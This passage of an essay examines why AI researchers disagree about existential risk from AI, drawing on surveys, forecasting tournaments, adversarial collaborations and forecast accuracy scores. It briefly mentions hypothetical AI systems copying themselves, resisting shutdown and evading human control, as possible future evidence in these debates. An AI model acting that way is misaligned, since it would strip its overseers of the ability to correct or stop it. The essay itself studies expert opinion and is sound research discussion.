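The same problem affects one of his most striking comparisons. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 20 people were familiar with the term, so the 15% is roughly three people. The seven safety researchers' average of 1.29 is too low for any of them to have agreed. If all seven were among the 20, about 23% of the remaining 13 would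 have agreed. The gap would shrink from 26 points to 18, and with so few people it could easily be chance.

### What the larger survey adds

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues has far more respondents, though it did not test what they knew about safety. It compares the beliefs of researchers in industry with those of academics, which provides some of the evidence missing from studies of company influence. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% in both groups. When respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, both groups also gave a median of 5% to the extremely bad one. Researchers in industry were slightly more hopeful, giving 12.75% to the extremely good outcome, compared with 10% for academics.

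Working for a company therefore doesn't seem to make the typical researcher much less worried. But "industry" covers everyone from a bank's data scientist to an engineer at a leading AI laboratory, and people in industry were much less likely than academics to respond. Company money could also influence both groups through grants and joint projects, and comparing the groups would not reveal that influence.

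Seniority makes little difference either. Of all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations. The share was 48% among those with at least 20 years in their current field. The lower share may be an effect of experience, or the field may have attracted different people when these researchers entered it.

The clearest difference by background is regional. Researchers who studied for their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction question, compared with 5% for those who studied in Europe or North America. They also expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. But on the question with five outcomes, researchers from Asia and North America both gave the extremely bad outcome a median of 5%. All these researchers publish at the same conferences, so differences in technical knowledge are unlikely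 to explain the gap. Earlier expected dates, different public debates about AI, or different readings of a question in English might explain some of it.

Grace and colleagues do not compare estimates of danger by subfield, although that would be the most direct test of whether a researcher's subfield matters. They asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, but used the answers to study the speed of progress. The anonymised data are public, so someone else may be able to make the comparison.

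They compared researchers from NeurIPS and ICML with those from the four venues added in 2023, which include AAAI and IJCAI, the general AI conferences where neural network researchers once felt out of place. The two groups' predicted dates for HLMI differed by only about three months. This suggests that the old division no longer affects expectations about timing, but the comparison doesn't separate the two camps well, because the added venues also include ICLR, which specialises in deep learning, and 529 people had published in both groups of venues.

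A survey of one subfield can't show how its researchers compare with others, because other surveys use different questions. In 2022, for example, 36% of 327 researchers who work on language processing agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. To learn whether they were unusually worried, someone would have to ask researchers in robotics or computer vision the same question.

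The survey data include almost no specialists in AI ethics. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that even the enlarged survey left out FAccT and AIES, which she called the top venues for AI and ethics. Academics and people in industry gave similar answers, but both groups were mostly technical researchers, and a comparison with ethicists might show a much larger difference between fields.

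### Do people learn to worry, or do worried people learn?

Prior thought was the only kind of knowledge associated with higher estimates in the 2023 survey. People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% on the extinction question, compared with 5% for those who had thought about them little or very little.

The medians of 9% and 5% are safer to use than the far larger difference in one appendix table. In that table, 71% of those who had thought more gave above 10% to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. But in another table, the median for that outcome is 5% in both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The medians of 9% and 5% come from a different question and don't have this problem.

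Grace and colleagues warn that the difference might be a selection effect, because people may think about a risk a lot *because* it worries them. Selection can produce a strong association even if nobody changes their mind. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 students are worried about AI, and a reading group on AI safety attracts 30% of the worried students and 5% of the others. The group would have 60 worried and 40 unworried members. A survey would then find that 60% of students who know the safety literature are worried, compared with 16% of those who don't, which could be mistaken for evidence that the readings are very persuasive.

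The best way to separate learning from selection is to decide by lottery who reads what. Field did this on a small scale. His survey software gave each respondent one of four short readings:

- "Of Myths and Moonshine", in which Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, explains the alignment problem.
- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy.
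- "Situational Awareness", a vivid account of rapid progress in the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.
- A WIRED article on preventing the misuse of AI, which does not mention AGI or existential risk and served as the comparison.

Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but Field found no statistically significant effect of any reading. Russell's text was the best received, which fits Gates's finding that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by people in their own field. Some readers were scathing, including one who complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

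Field takes the lack of movement as a sign that people's worldviews are hard to revise. The result also counts against his suggestion that scepticism comes mainly from unfamiliarity, since supplying some of the missing arguments barely changed anyone's mind. However, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The 87 participants were divided among four readings, so each reading had about 22 readers. If the changes in people's answers had a standard deviation of 0.75 points, a reading would have had to move the average answer about 0.6 points further than the WIRED article did for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about a third of the gap between the safety researchers and everyone else. Five minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for months of study, and people who have just written down their opinions may not want to contradict themselves.

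In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a summary of the same argument by Russell, which holds that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". After reading it, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. They had just read the argument, so ignorance of it can't explain that judgment. Many researchers seem able to accept that the safety case describes a problem without treating it as a reason to change what they do.

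*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers an explanation from the safety side. It suggests that most machine-learning researchers have no confident theory of why AI will go well, but assume that things go well by default and that nothing needs to change without overwhelming evidence to the contrary. A sceptic could reply that this is a sensible attitude to predictions of disaster, since most of them turn out to be wrong.

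If the post is right, many respondents have no settled opinion for their knowledge to predict, and they work out an answer when a survey asks for one. Open questions provide some support for this, because existential threat was not a prominent answer when researchers could name any worry about AI, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

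A stronger test would follow people who learn about AI safety for reasons unrelated to their opinions. If a university required a randomly chosen half of its computer science students to take a term-long course on the subject, any lasting difference in opinion between the halves could be attributed to the course. Teachers would need to present the objections as fully as the arguments for concern, or the test would measure the effect of one-sided teaching.

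### Being close to the work

Surveys of familiarity measure how much people know. Sociologists of science have found it useful to ask how people acquired their knowledge and what they can do with it.

Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field. People with interactional expertise can't, but they can discuss the work competently with those who do it, usually after spending a long time among them. Collins studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades without becoming one. In a test, he and a physicist wrote answers to the same technical questions, and most of the physicists who compared the answers could not tell which were his.

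Most of the academics in Field's survey have contributory expertise in machine learning, but his questions about safety terms don't establish whether they have either kind of expertise in safety research. A person can recognise the phrase "scalable oversight" after skimming one abstract, or understand the problem well but know it by another name. A better measure would copy Collins's test by asking sceptics to state the case for existential risk, and safety researchers the case against it, well enough to convince people who hold that view that they share it. This would also separate understanding an argument from accepting it, because a sceptic who passes has evidently not rejected the argument out of ignorance.

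Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of how engineers developed guidance systems for nuclear missiles, describes how people's certainty about the missiles' accuracy varied with their distance from the work. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions went into them and had doubts. People who were committed to the missiles but had not done the measurements trusted the figures most. Outsiders who opposed the missiles, or preferred rival weapons, also had doubts. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work is high at both ends and dips in the middle.

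A 2023 poll of American voters that Grace and colleagues cite roughly resembles MacKenzie's pattern. The third of voters who had tried AI were generally less concerned about it than those who had not. AI researchers, who know it best, were about as concerned as the voters who had never used it. But MacKenzie wrote about uncertainty, not concern, and the researchers and voters answered different questions, so the resemblance may mean little.

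People on either side of the dispute about advanced AI could occupy the middle position. A sales director may be sure that the company's models are under control because the engineers have said so. A student who has read persuasive essays, but has never trained a model or looked for flaws in the arguments, may be equally sure that the models will escape control. MacKenzie's theory predicts that both will be confident, but it doesn't show which is right.

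People close to the work may also be less aware of its weaknesses than the theory suggests. Myanna Lahsen's 2005 study of climate modellers found that some were too attached to their models to recognise weaknesses that other atmospheric scientists could see. The 2023 survey could help show which pattern holds in AI, because people who spread the 100% more widely across the five outcomes are less certain. Researchers who work on the most capable models could be compared with others on this measure, but too few of them answer such surveys to make this easy.

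### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

If experts disagreed mainly because their fields are separate, people with the same technical background should largely agree. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have unusually similar backgrounds. LeCun worked in Hinton's Toronto laboratory as a young researcher, and later worked with Bengio at Bell Laboratories. All three defended neural networks when most AI researchers ignored the approach. They co-wrote a widely read review of deep learning for *Nature* in 2015 and shared the 2018 Turing Award.

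Hinton and Bengio now consider advanced AI a serious threat to humanity, but LeCun does not. According to International Business Times Australia, Hinton told a conference in Geneva in 2026 that "we don't know whether we can coexist with superintelligent AI". Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". He once thought such AI was decades or centuries away and now thinks it may be only a few years away. He worries most about agency, meaning systems that act rather than just answer questions. TVW reports that LeCun thinks the danger of an unstoppable takeover is overblown.

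Employers don't explain the pattern well. Hinton spent about ten years at Google and LeCun about ten at Meta, while Bengio stayed at his university in Montreal. On that basis, Hinton should agree with LeCun. Hinton said he left Google partly so that he could speak freely, so a job may affect what people say in public. But LeCun's position has changed little since he left Meta, although he now has his own company to promote.

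Distance from the work doesn't explain the disagreement either. Hinton says nobody knows how to estimate the risk, which fits MacKenzie's description of insiders as doubtful. But LeCun is just as much an insider, and he is confident that engineers' mistakes will not wipe out humanity.

Three people can't disprove a statistical tendency, especially when they are famous partly for disagreeing, but Field's figures suggest that they are not unusual. Two respondents chosen at random would typically differ by about 1.3 points on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with about 1.2 for two from the same profession.

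Working in separate fields can't explain why Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether humanity would get a second chance after losing control of AI, since both have thought about the question. LeCun has kept different company from Bengio in recent years. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and spends much of his time with people who study catastrophic risks, while LeCun has spent his building new kinds of AI system. But LeCun has heard the arguments for existential risk many times, often from Hinton and Bengio themselves. Separate fields can explain why someone like a specialist in computer vision has never considered the question.

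## What happens when experts who disagree test one another's arguments?

The Forecasting Research Institute has recorded people's estimates before and after they debated one another. Nobody has done this for LeCun, Hinton and Bengio, who have argued about AI for years. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts spent four months forecasting threats such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

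### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them with a team from their own group, joined a mixed team of superforecasters and experts, and read another team's arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted to reward both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can check a forecast about extinction by 2100 in time to pay out a prize, so the organisers could score only the short-range forecasts against actual outcomes.

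General experts on existential risk gave a median of 4.75% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The first two groups were small, with 15 and 29 people. The AI experts gave a median of 12% for the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity, compared with 2.13% among superforecasters.

According to Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was meant to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill so that both groups would reach the same good predictions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much. Neither group had an obviously better record for the other to defer to, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing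 Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two about equally accurate overall on short-range questions.

Critics thought the debate had been too shallow to change anyone's mind. Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before and had too many other questions to answer. Peter McCluskey, a participant, wrote that after so long on the forum LessWrong, he had almost forgotten that intelligent people could see recent AI progress as hype, and he was unprepared to argue with them. If his experience was typical, the tournament brought together people from separate communities without giving them enough time to learn how the others thought.

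### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

The institute designed a second study to answer these criticisms, this time as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the collaboration, which took place in April and May 2023.

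The organisers recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended or approved these concerned participants, so it would be hard to argue that their side lacked good advocates.

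The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Field's respondents, by comparison, had read for about five minutes.

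The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the one in the AI Impacts question because it excludes a world in which AI systems permanently rule over billions of comfortable people.

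| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, but the debate probably caused little of that change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, another had moved some probability from extinction to a takeover that people survive, and the sixth gave no reason. A control group that made the same forecasts without any debate would have shown how much the news alone changed people's estimates.

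By the end, the most worried sceptic (2%) and the least worried member of the concerned group (2.4%) nearly agreed. Members of the concerned group still differed from one another by more than 50 percentage points, although they had similar knowledge and many belonged to the same community.

Ignorance of the other side's case doesn't explain the remaining gap well. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best three arguments on each side. The lists that sceptics wrote for the concerned group looked much like the concerned group's own, and vice versa. This resembles a weaker version of the test that Collins took with the physicists, because the organisers judged the similarity themselves and knew who had written each list. Some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence on this point "moderate", which seems right.

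Experts in other subjects don't change their minds much more easily. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had tried adversarial collaboration reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Those who reported no clear change could often still say more exactly when each theory held.

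### Looking for a question that would change minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on the 33 most promising, and about an hour each on four that the organisers worked out in more detail. For every crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers could then calculate how likely each person must think a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

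Rosenberg and colleagues first scored each crux by its *value of information*, which measures how much a person can expect to learn from the answer. In one of their examples, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and the chance of some event at 20%. Her estimate of the risk would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), as they must, because someone who expects her estimate to be higher on average later should already have raised it. For at least half the people in each group, resolving the best crux would be at least 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI would cause the catastrophe.

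An event scores zero as evidence if it would not change a participant's estimate of existential risk, however terrible it is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a collection of the study's data and code, gives the example of a participant who puts the risk at 3% and would keep it there after a cyberattack that killed or injured a hundred people.

The other score, the *value of discrimination*, measures how much learning the answer should narrow or widen the gap between two people. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without human help. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

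This number is so small partly for a mathematical reason. Suppose a concerned expert puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic at 1%, and both think a crux is equally likely to turn out either way. Each person's later estimates must average to their current one, so the gap must still average 19 points, unless one answer would make the sceptic the more worried one. To expect a smaller gap, the two usually have to disagree about the crux itself. If the concerned expert thinks a dangerous ability is 80% likely to appear and the sceptic thinks it is 10% likely, either result will surprise one of them. The concerned expert might go to 24% if it appears and 4% if it doesn't, and the sceptic to 5.5% or 0.5%. The gap would then shrink to 18.5 points if the ability appears and 3.5 if it doesn't.

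Low estimates also limit how much a sceptic can expect to change their mind. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever rise above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already contributes the full 0.1% to their current estimate.

The best cruxes for the concerned participants were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI systems. A breakthrough in alignment research might therefore reassure the concerned participants but matter little to the sceptics. The much-debated economic effects of AI over the next few years were a weak crux for both groups.

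One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that participants would take a change among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence, though they may simply follow their friends. In either case, two communities that trust different people could each wait for its own members to change their minds first.

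The institute's team published a journal version of the study in 2025, but most of the cruxes won't be settled until 2030. The break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of real event sceptics said they would take seriously. However, it doesn't clearly meet the METR criterion, which also requires an AI system to resist being shut down outside a controlled environment. Asking the same 22 people the same questions now would show whether the sceptics have changed their views as much as they predicted.

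### Closer over a thousand years than over a century

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that at least one would happen was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%.

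The two groups disagree mainly about when such things would happen. They were asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, less than 3 percentage points would fall before 2100. The concerned group puts most of its 40% in this century.

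The sceptics also expected AI to become highly capable this century. Their median chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. Some of them argued that an AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that many tasks would still need people. They also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, including people in remote places.

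That last point seems to explain only part of the agreement. Both groups were also asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, which wouldn't require it to reach every island. The sceptics' median rose to 1%, but the concerned group's rose to 32%. Most of the agreement over a thousand years therefore seems to come from the longer period, or from the outcomes in which people survive but live badly. The two groups may also have quite different disasters in mind, even though their totals are similar.

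### Why the same evidence can leave people further apart

Two people can learn the same fact, reason about it correctly and disagree more than before. This is possible under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability in light of evidence. In its simplest form, the rule starts with a person's odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. It multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

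Suppose a sceptic initially puts the risk at 0.1% and a concerned expert puts it at 20%, close to the medians in the 2023 study. They then see an experimental result that both agree would be five times more likely if the risk is real than if it isn't.

1. The sceptic's odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying by five gives 5 to 999, or about 0.5%.
2. The concerned expert's odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying by five gives 5 to 4, or about 56%.

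The sceptic's estimate is now five times what it was, which is as far as the evidence requires it to move, yet the gap between the two experts has grown from 20 percentage points to 55. Equally strong reassuring evidence would have narrowed the gap, with the concerned expert falling to about 5% and the sceptic to 0.02%.

Enough alarming evidence would also close the gap. After five independent results of this strength, the sceptic would be at 76% and the concerned expert at 99.9%. But results in AI research are rarely independent, since ten experiments on similar models may share the same flaw.

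The two people would also have to agree that each result was five times more likely if the risk is real, and their starting views can affect this too. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that if participants learned that an AI had resisted being shut down, a worried participant might picture it defying powerful governments, while a sceptic might assume it had met the definition only on a technicality.

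Robert Aumann proved that rational people must arrive at the same estimate if they start from identical probabilities and all know one another's current estimates and rationality. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, which summarises the result, calls the assumption of identical starting probabilities problematic in practice. The sceptics and the concerned experts certainly didn't start from identical probabilities, so the theorem doesn't rule out lasting disagreement between them.

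### Where the starting probabilities come from

People set their starting probabilities partly from base rates, which are how often similar things have happened before. The sceptics in the 2023 study tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. Both patterns are real, but the two groups disagree about which one advanced AI resembles. Evidence can help a little, as when one participant changed an estimate after learning more about those extinctions.

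A starting probability also depends on who has to prove their case. Sceptics stressed that many separate things would have to go wrong before everyone died, so the risk shrinks with each step, as it did with the five premises about instrumental convergence. One concerned participant replied that survival is what requires many things to go right. If five things must go right and each has a 90% chance, the risk that at least one goes wrong is 41%. Neither way of counting is a mistake, but they differ in which outcome they treat as needing explanation.

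*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the problem with a six-sided die. You know that one side has a star and two don't, but you know nothing about the other three. If asked how confident you are that a star will come up, you might answer 1/6, counting only the star you are sure of. If asked whether a star *could* come up, you might answer 4/6, counting the three unknown sides as well. Someone who wants proof of danger before worrying will lean towards the low number, and someone who wants proof of safety will lean towards the high one. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, and favours methods that report the two numbers separately, as "belief" and "plausibility". If sceptics and concerned experts reported both, some might find that they agree on what is known and differ only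 in how they treat what is unknown.

How much people trust theoretical arguments can make an even bigger difference. Suppose two people understand an argument equally well. It would put the risk at 50% if it were sound, and both would otherwise put the risk at 0.1%. The first thinks such arguments are sound 60% of the time and ends up at 30%. The second has seen so many clever predictions fail that she gives this one a 1% chance of being sound, and she ends up at 0.6%. In the 2023 study, the sceptics typically wanted a real demonstration before they would change their estimates, and many of Steinhardt's engineers reason the same way.

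These habits are open to criticism, and both readers could check how often multi-step arguments about new technology have turned out to be right. But people who debate AI for eight weeks will not usually discuss how they came to trust one kind of evidence over another.

### Anonymous rounds and a public lecture

Other formats, such as the Delphi study, avoid some of the problems of debate. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. This should reduce the influence of famous experts and clear up misunderstandings about the questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study of 272 specialists, had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

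By the end, the experts agreed more often about which groups were extremely vulnerable to a risk than about which were moderately vulnerable. The study counted an answer as a consensus if at least 90% of the ratings fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale and a majority fell exactly on it. Where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the answers met this standard, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable".

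The experts did not agree about the worst outcomes. They estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A catastrophe on that scale is far short of extinction, so their estimates can't be compared with the tournament's. The average for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%, but experts "diverge sharply" on such probabilities, especially where there are no past cases to go by, as with misaligned AI. The study concludes that the Delphi method exposes these disagreements without resolving them.

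Agreement in the last round doesn't prove that the rounds produced it, because the experts may have agreed from the start. To show convergence, one would have to compare the spread of the same people's answers in September and November. Even that comparison could mislead. The later questionnaires came with people's earlier answers already filled in, which made it easy to leave them unchanged, and some people may have moved towards the middle because they saw charts of others' answers, without being persuaded.

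The study suggests trying adversarial collaboration on the remaining disagreements. The 2023 experiment gives little reason to expect that this would resolve them, though collaboration might show more precisely what they are.

At first sight, argument seems to have worked much better at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised objections, and took questions afterward. Their joint paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compares the answers that 89 people gave in surveys before and after the event. Their median estimate of existential risk rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

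However, 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer afterwards, while 29 gave a higher one and six a lower one. Newcomers changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine became more worried and none became less so. Of the ten self-described experts, two became less worried and none became more so. Before the event, people's estimates did not clearly differ with their familiarity with the subject, but afterwards those who were more familiar tended to give lower ones.

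Ten experts are too few to show that expertise makes people harder to persuade, even with good arguments. The newcomers had just listened to a speaker who hoped to alarm them, and some may have answered as they thought they should. A survey a few months later would show whether the change lasted. Still, the pattern fits the other studies. Hearing an argument for the first time can change someone's view a lot, while people who have heard it before have mostly decided how convincing they find it. The sceptics of 2023 had already heard the arguments during four months of the tournament.

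### Agreeing on what to do

People who give different probabilities of catastrophe can still want the same policy. At the Harvard event, 93% of the audience agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but only 57% put the risk at 40% or more, so at least a third supported the priority while giving a lower estimate. In the Delphi study, experts who disagreed about the chance of catastrophe mostly agreed that the companies building general-purpose AI, along with governments and other regulators, bear a high or primary responsibility for preventing it.

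Many of the 2023 sceptics didn't find their own estimates reassuring. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high".

A joint statement from 2025 was a more direct attempt to find common ground. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI will remain a normal technology for the foreseeable future, wrote it with people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and become far more capable than people within a few years. The two sides still disagreed about how likely that was. But they agreed that AI as powerful as the scenario describes would not be a normal technology if it did arrive soon, that alignment remains unsolved, and that more transparency from AI companies would help. People can support such measures as a modest precaution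 if they expect slow change, or as a first step if they expect an emergency.

Agreement of this kind becomes harder as the measures become more expensive. Suppose a policy would halve the existential risk. For someone who starts at 20%, it removes a 10% chance of catastrophe, which would justify enormous costs. For someone who starts at 0.12%, it removes a 0.06% chance, or about one in 1,700, which is still easily enough to justify making companies report dangerous incidents. The difference between 0.12% and 20% matters again for the temporary ban on more capable AI that Coxon has suggested, because whether the smaller reduction would justify a ban depends on what the ban would cost and what benefits people would lose.

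## Which experts have forecast AI better so far?

When people still disagree after debate as widely as the sceptics and the concerned experts did in 2023, one can check whose earlier predictions came true. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, faced a similar puzzle in the 1980s. Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made it unclear what "expert" meant.

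Forecasting takes different skills from technical work. An engineer asked to predict the best AI system's score on a computer-security test next December may know which training methods look promising. But the forecast should also account for how much companies spend, how quickly similar scores have risen, and whether a company will publish a result that makes its model look dangerous. A good forecaster weighs all of this and gives a probability that is neither overconfident nor too cautious.

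*AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that subject experts often forecast poorly in their own field, and that superforecasters' skill in one subject doesn't necessarily carry over to another. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters working in their usual subjects could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

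### Keeping score

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. As *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) explains, it is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an engineer gives a 90% chance that AI will pass each of two tests this year, while a forecaster gives 70% for the first and 40% for the second. AI passes only the first. The engineer scores 0.01 and 0.81, an average of 0.41. The forecaster scores 0.09 and 0.16, an average of 0.125. Someone who answered 50% to everything would get 0.25, so the engineer did worse than that by being too confident about the second test. The combined forecasts of users on Metaculus, a large forecasting website, have scored between 0.107 and 0.126 on past questions, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint*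 (2026). Comparing scores is fair only if people answer the same questions, because everyone scores well on easy ones.

Scoring forecasts while some questions are still open can also make forecasters look too pessimistic. If a website asks about ten inventions that might arrive at any time before 2030, then by 2025 only those that have arrived will have a definite result. A scorer who counts only these will see no failures to arrive. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) found 35 such events among 2,018 on Metaculus, only 1.7% of the sample, but they visibly changed how accurate the forecasts appeared.

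### What happened to the tournament forecasts

The 2022 tournament allows a fair comparison because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions. Three years later, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, on subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to AI advances that later happened.

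| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Top score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Top score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so more, giving the four results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. The figures for the three test scores probably refer to the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, a forecaster whose middle guess was exactly right would have given 50%, so the forecasts were better than the figures suggest. On that reading, the experts' 43.5% for QuALITY was nearly perfect, but the superforecasters' 7.2% for MMLU was still a clear miss.

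The gold medal may exaggerate the forecasters' pessimism, because AI could have won one in any year and the question could be settled early only if AI won early. This is less of a problem for the test scores, since the top score on a test can be checked on any date. But all four results came from the same period of rapid progress, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones.

On climate technology, the superforecasters did better. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their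 forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

Across all the questions, neither experts nor superforecasters were clearly more accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public, but as individuals they failed to beat the crude rules of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. Assuming no change would have been a terrible way to forecast AI test scores, so the caution that helped people on most of the tournament's questions made their AI forecasts less accurate.

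The institute also found that all the correlations between the accuracy of people's short-range forecasts and their estimates of existential risk were close to zero. This weakens the argument that the experts' higher extinction estimates must be more trustworthy because the experts, as a group, were less wrong about AI progress. But the test was not very sensitive. A participant's accuracy score included hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and even with all 169 participants, chance alone could produce a correlation of about 0.15 in either direction.

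### Forecasts that AI has already overtaken

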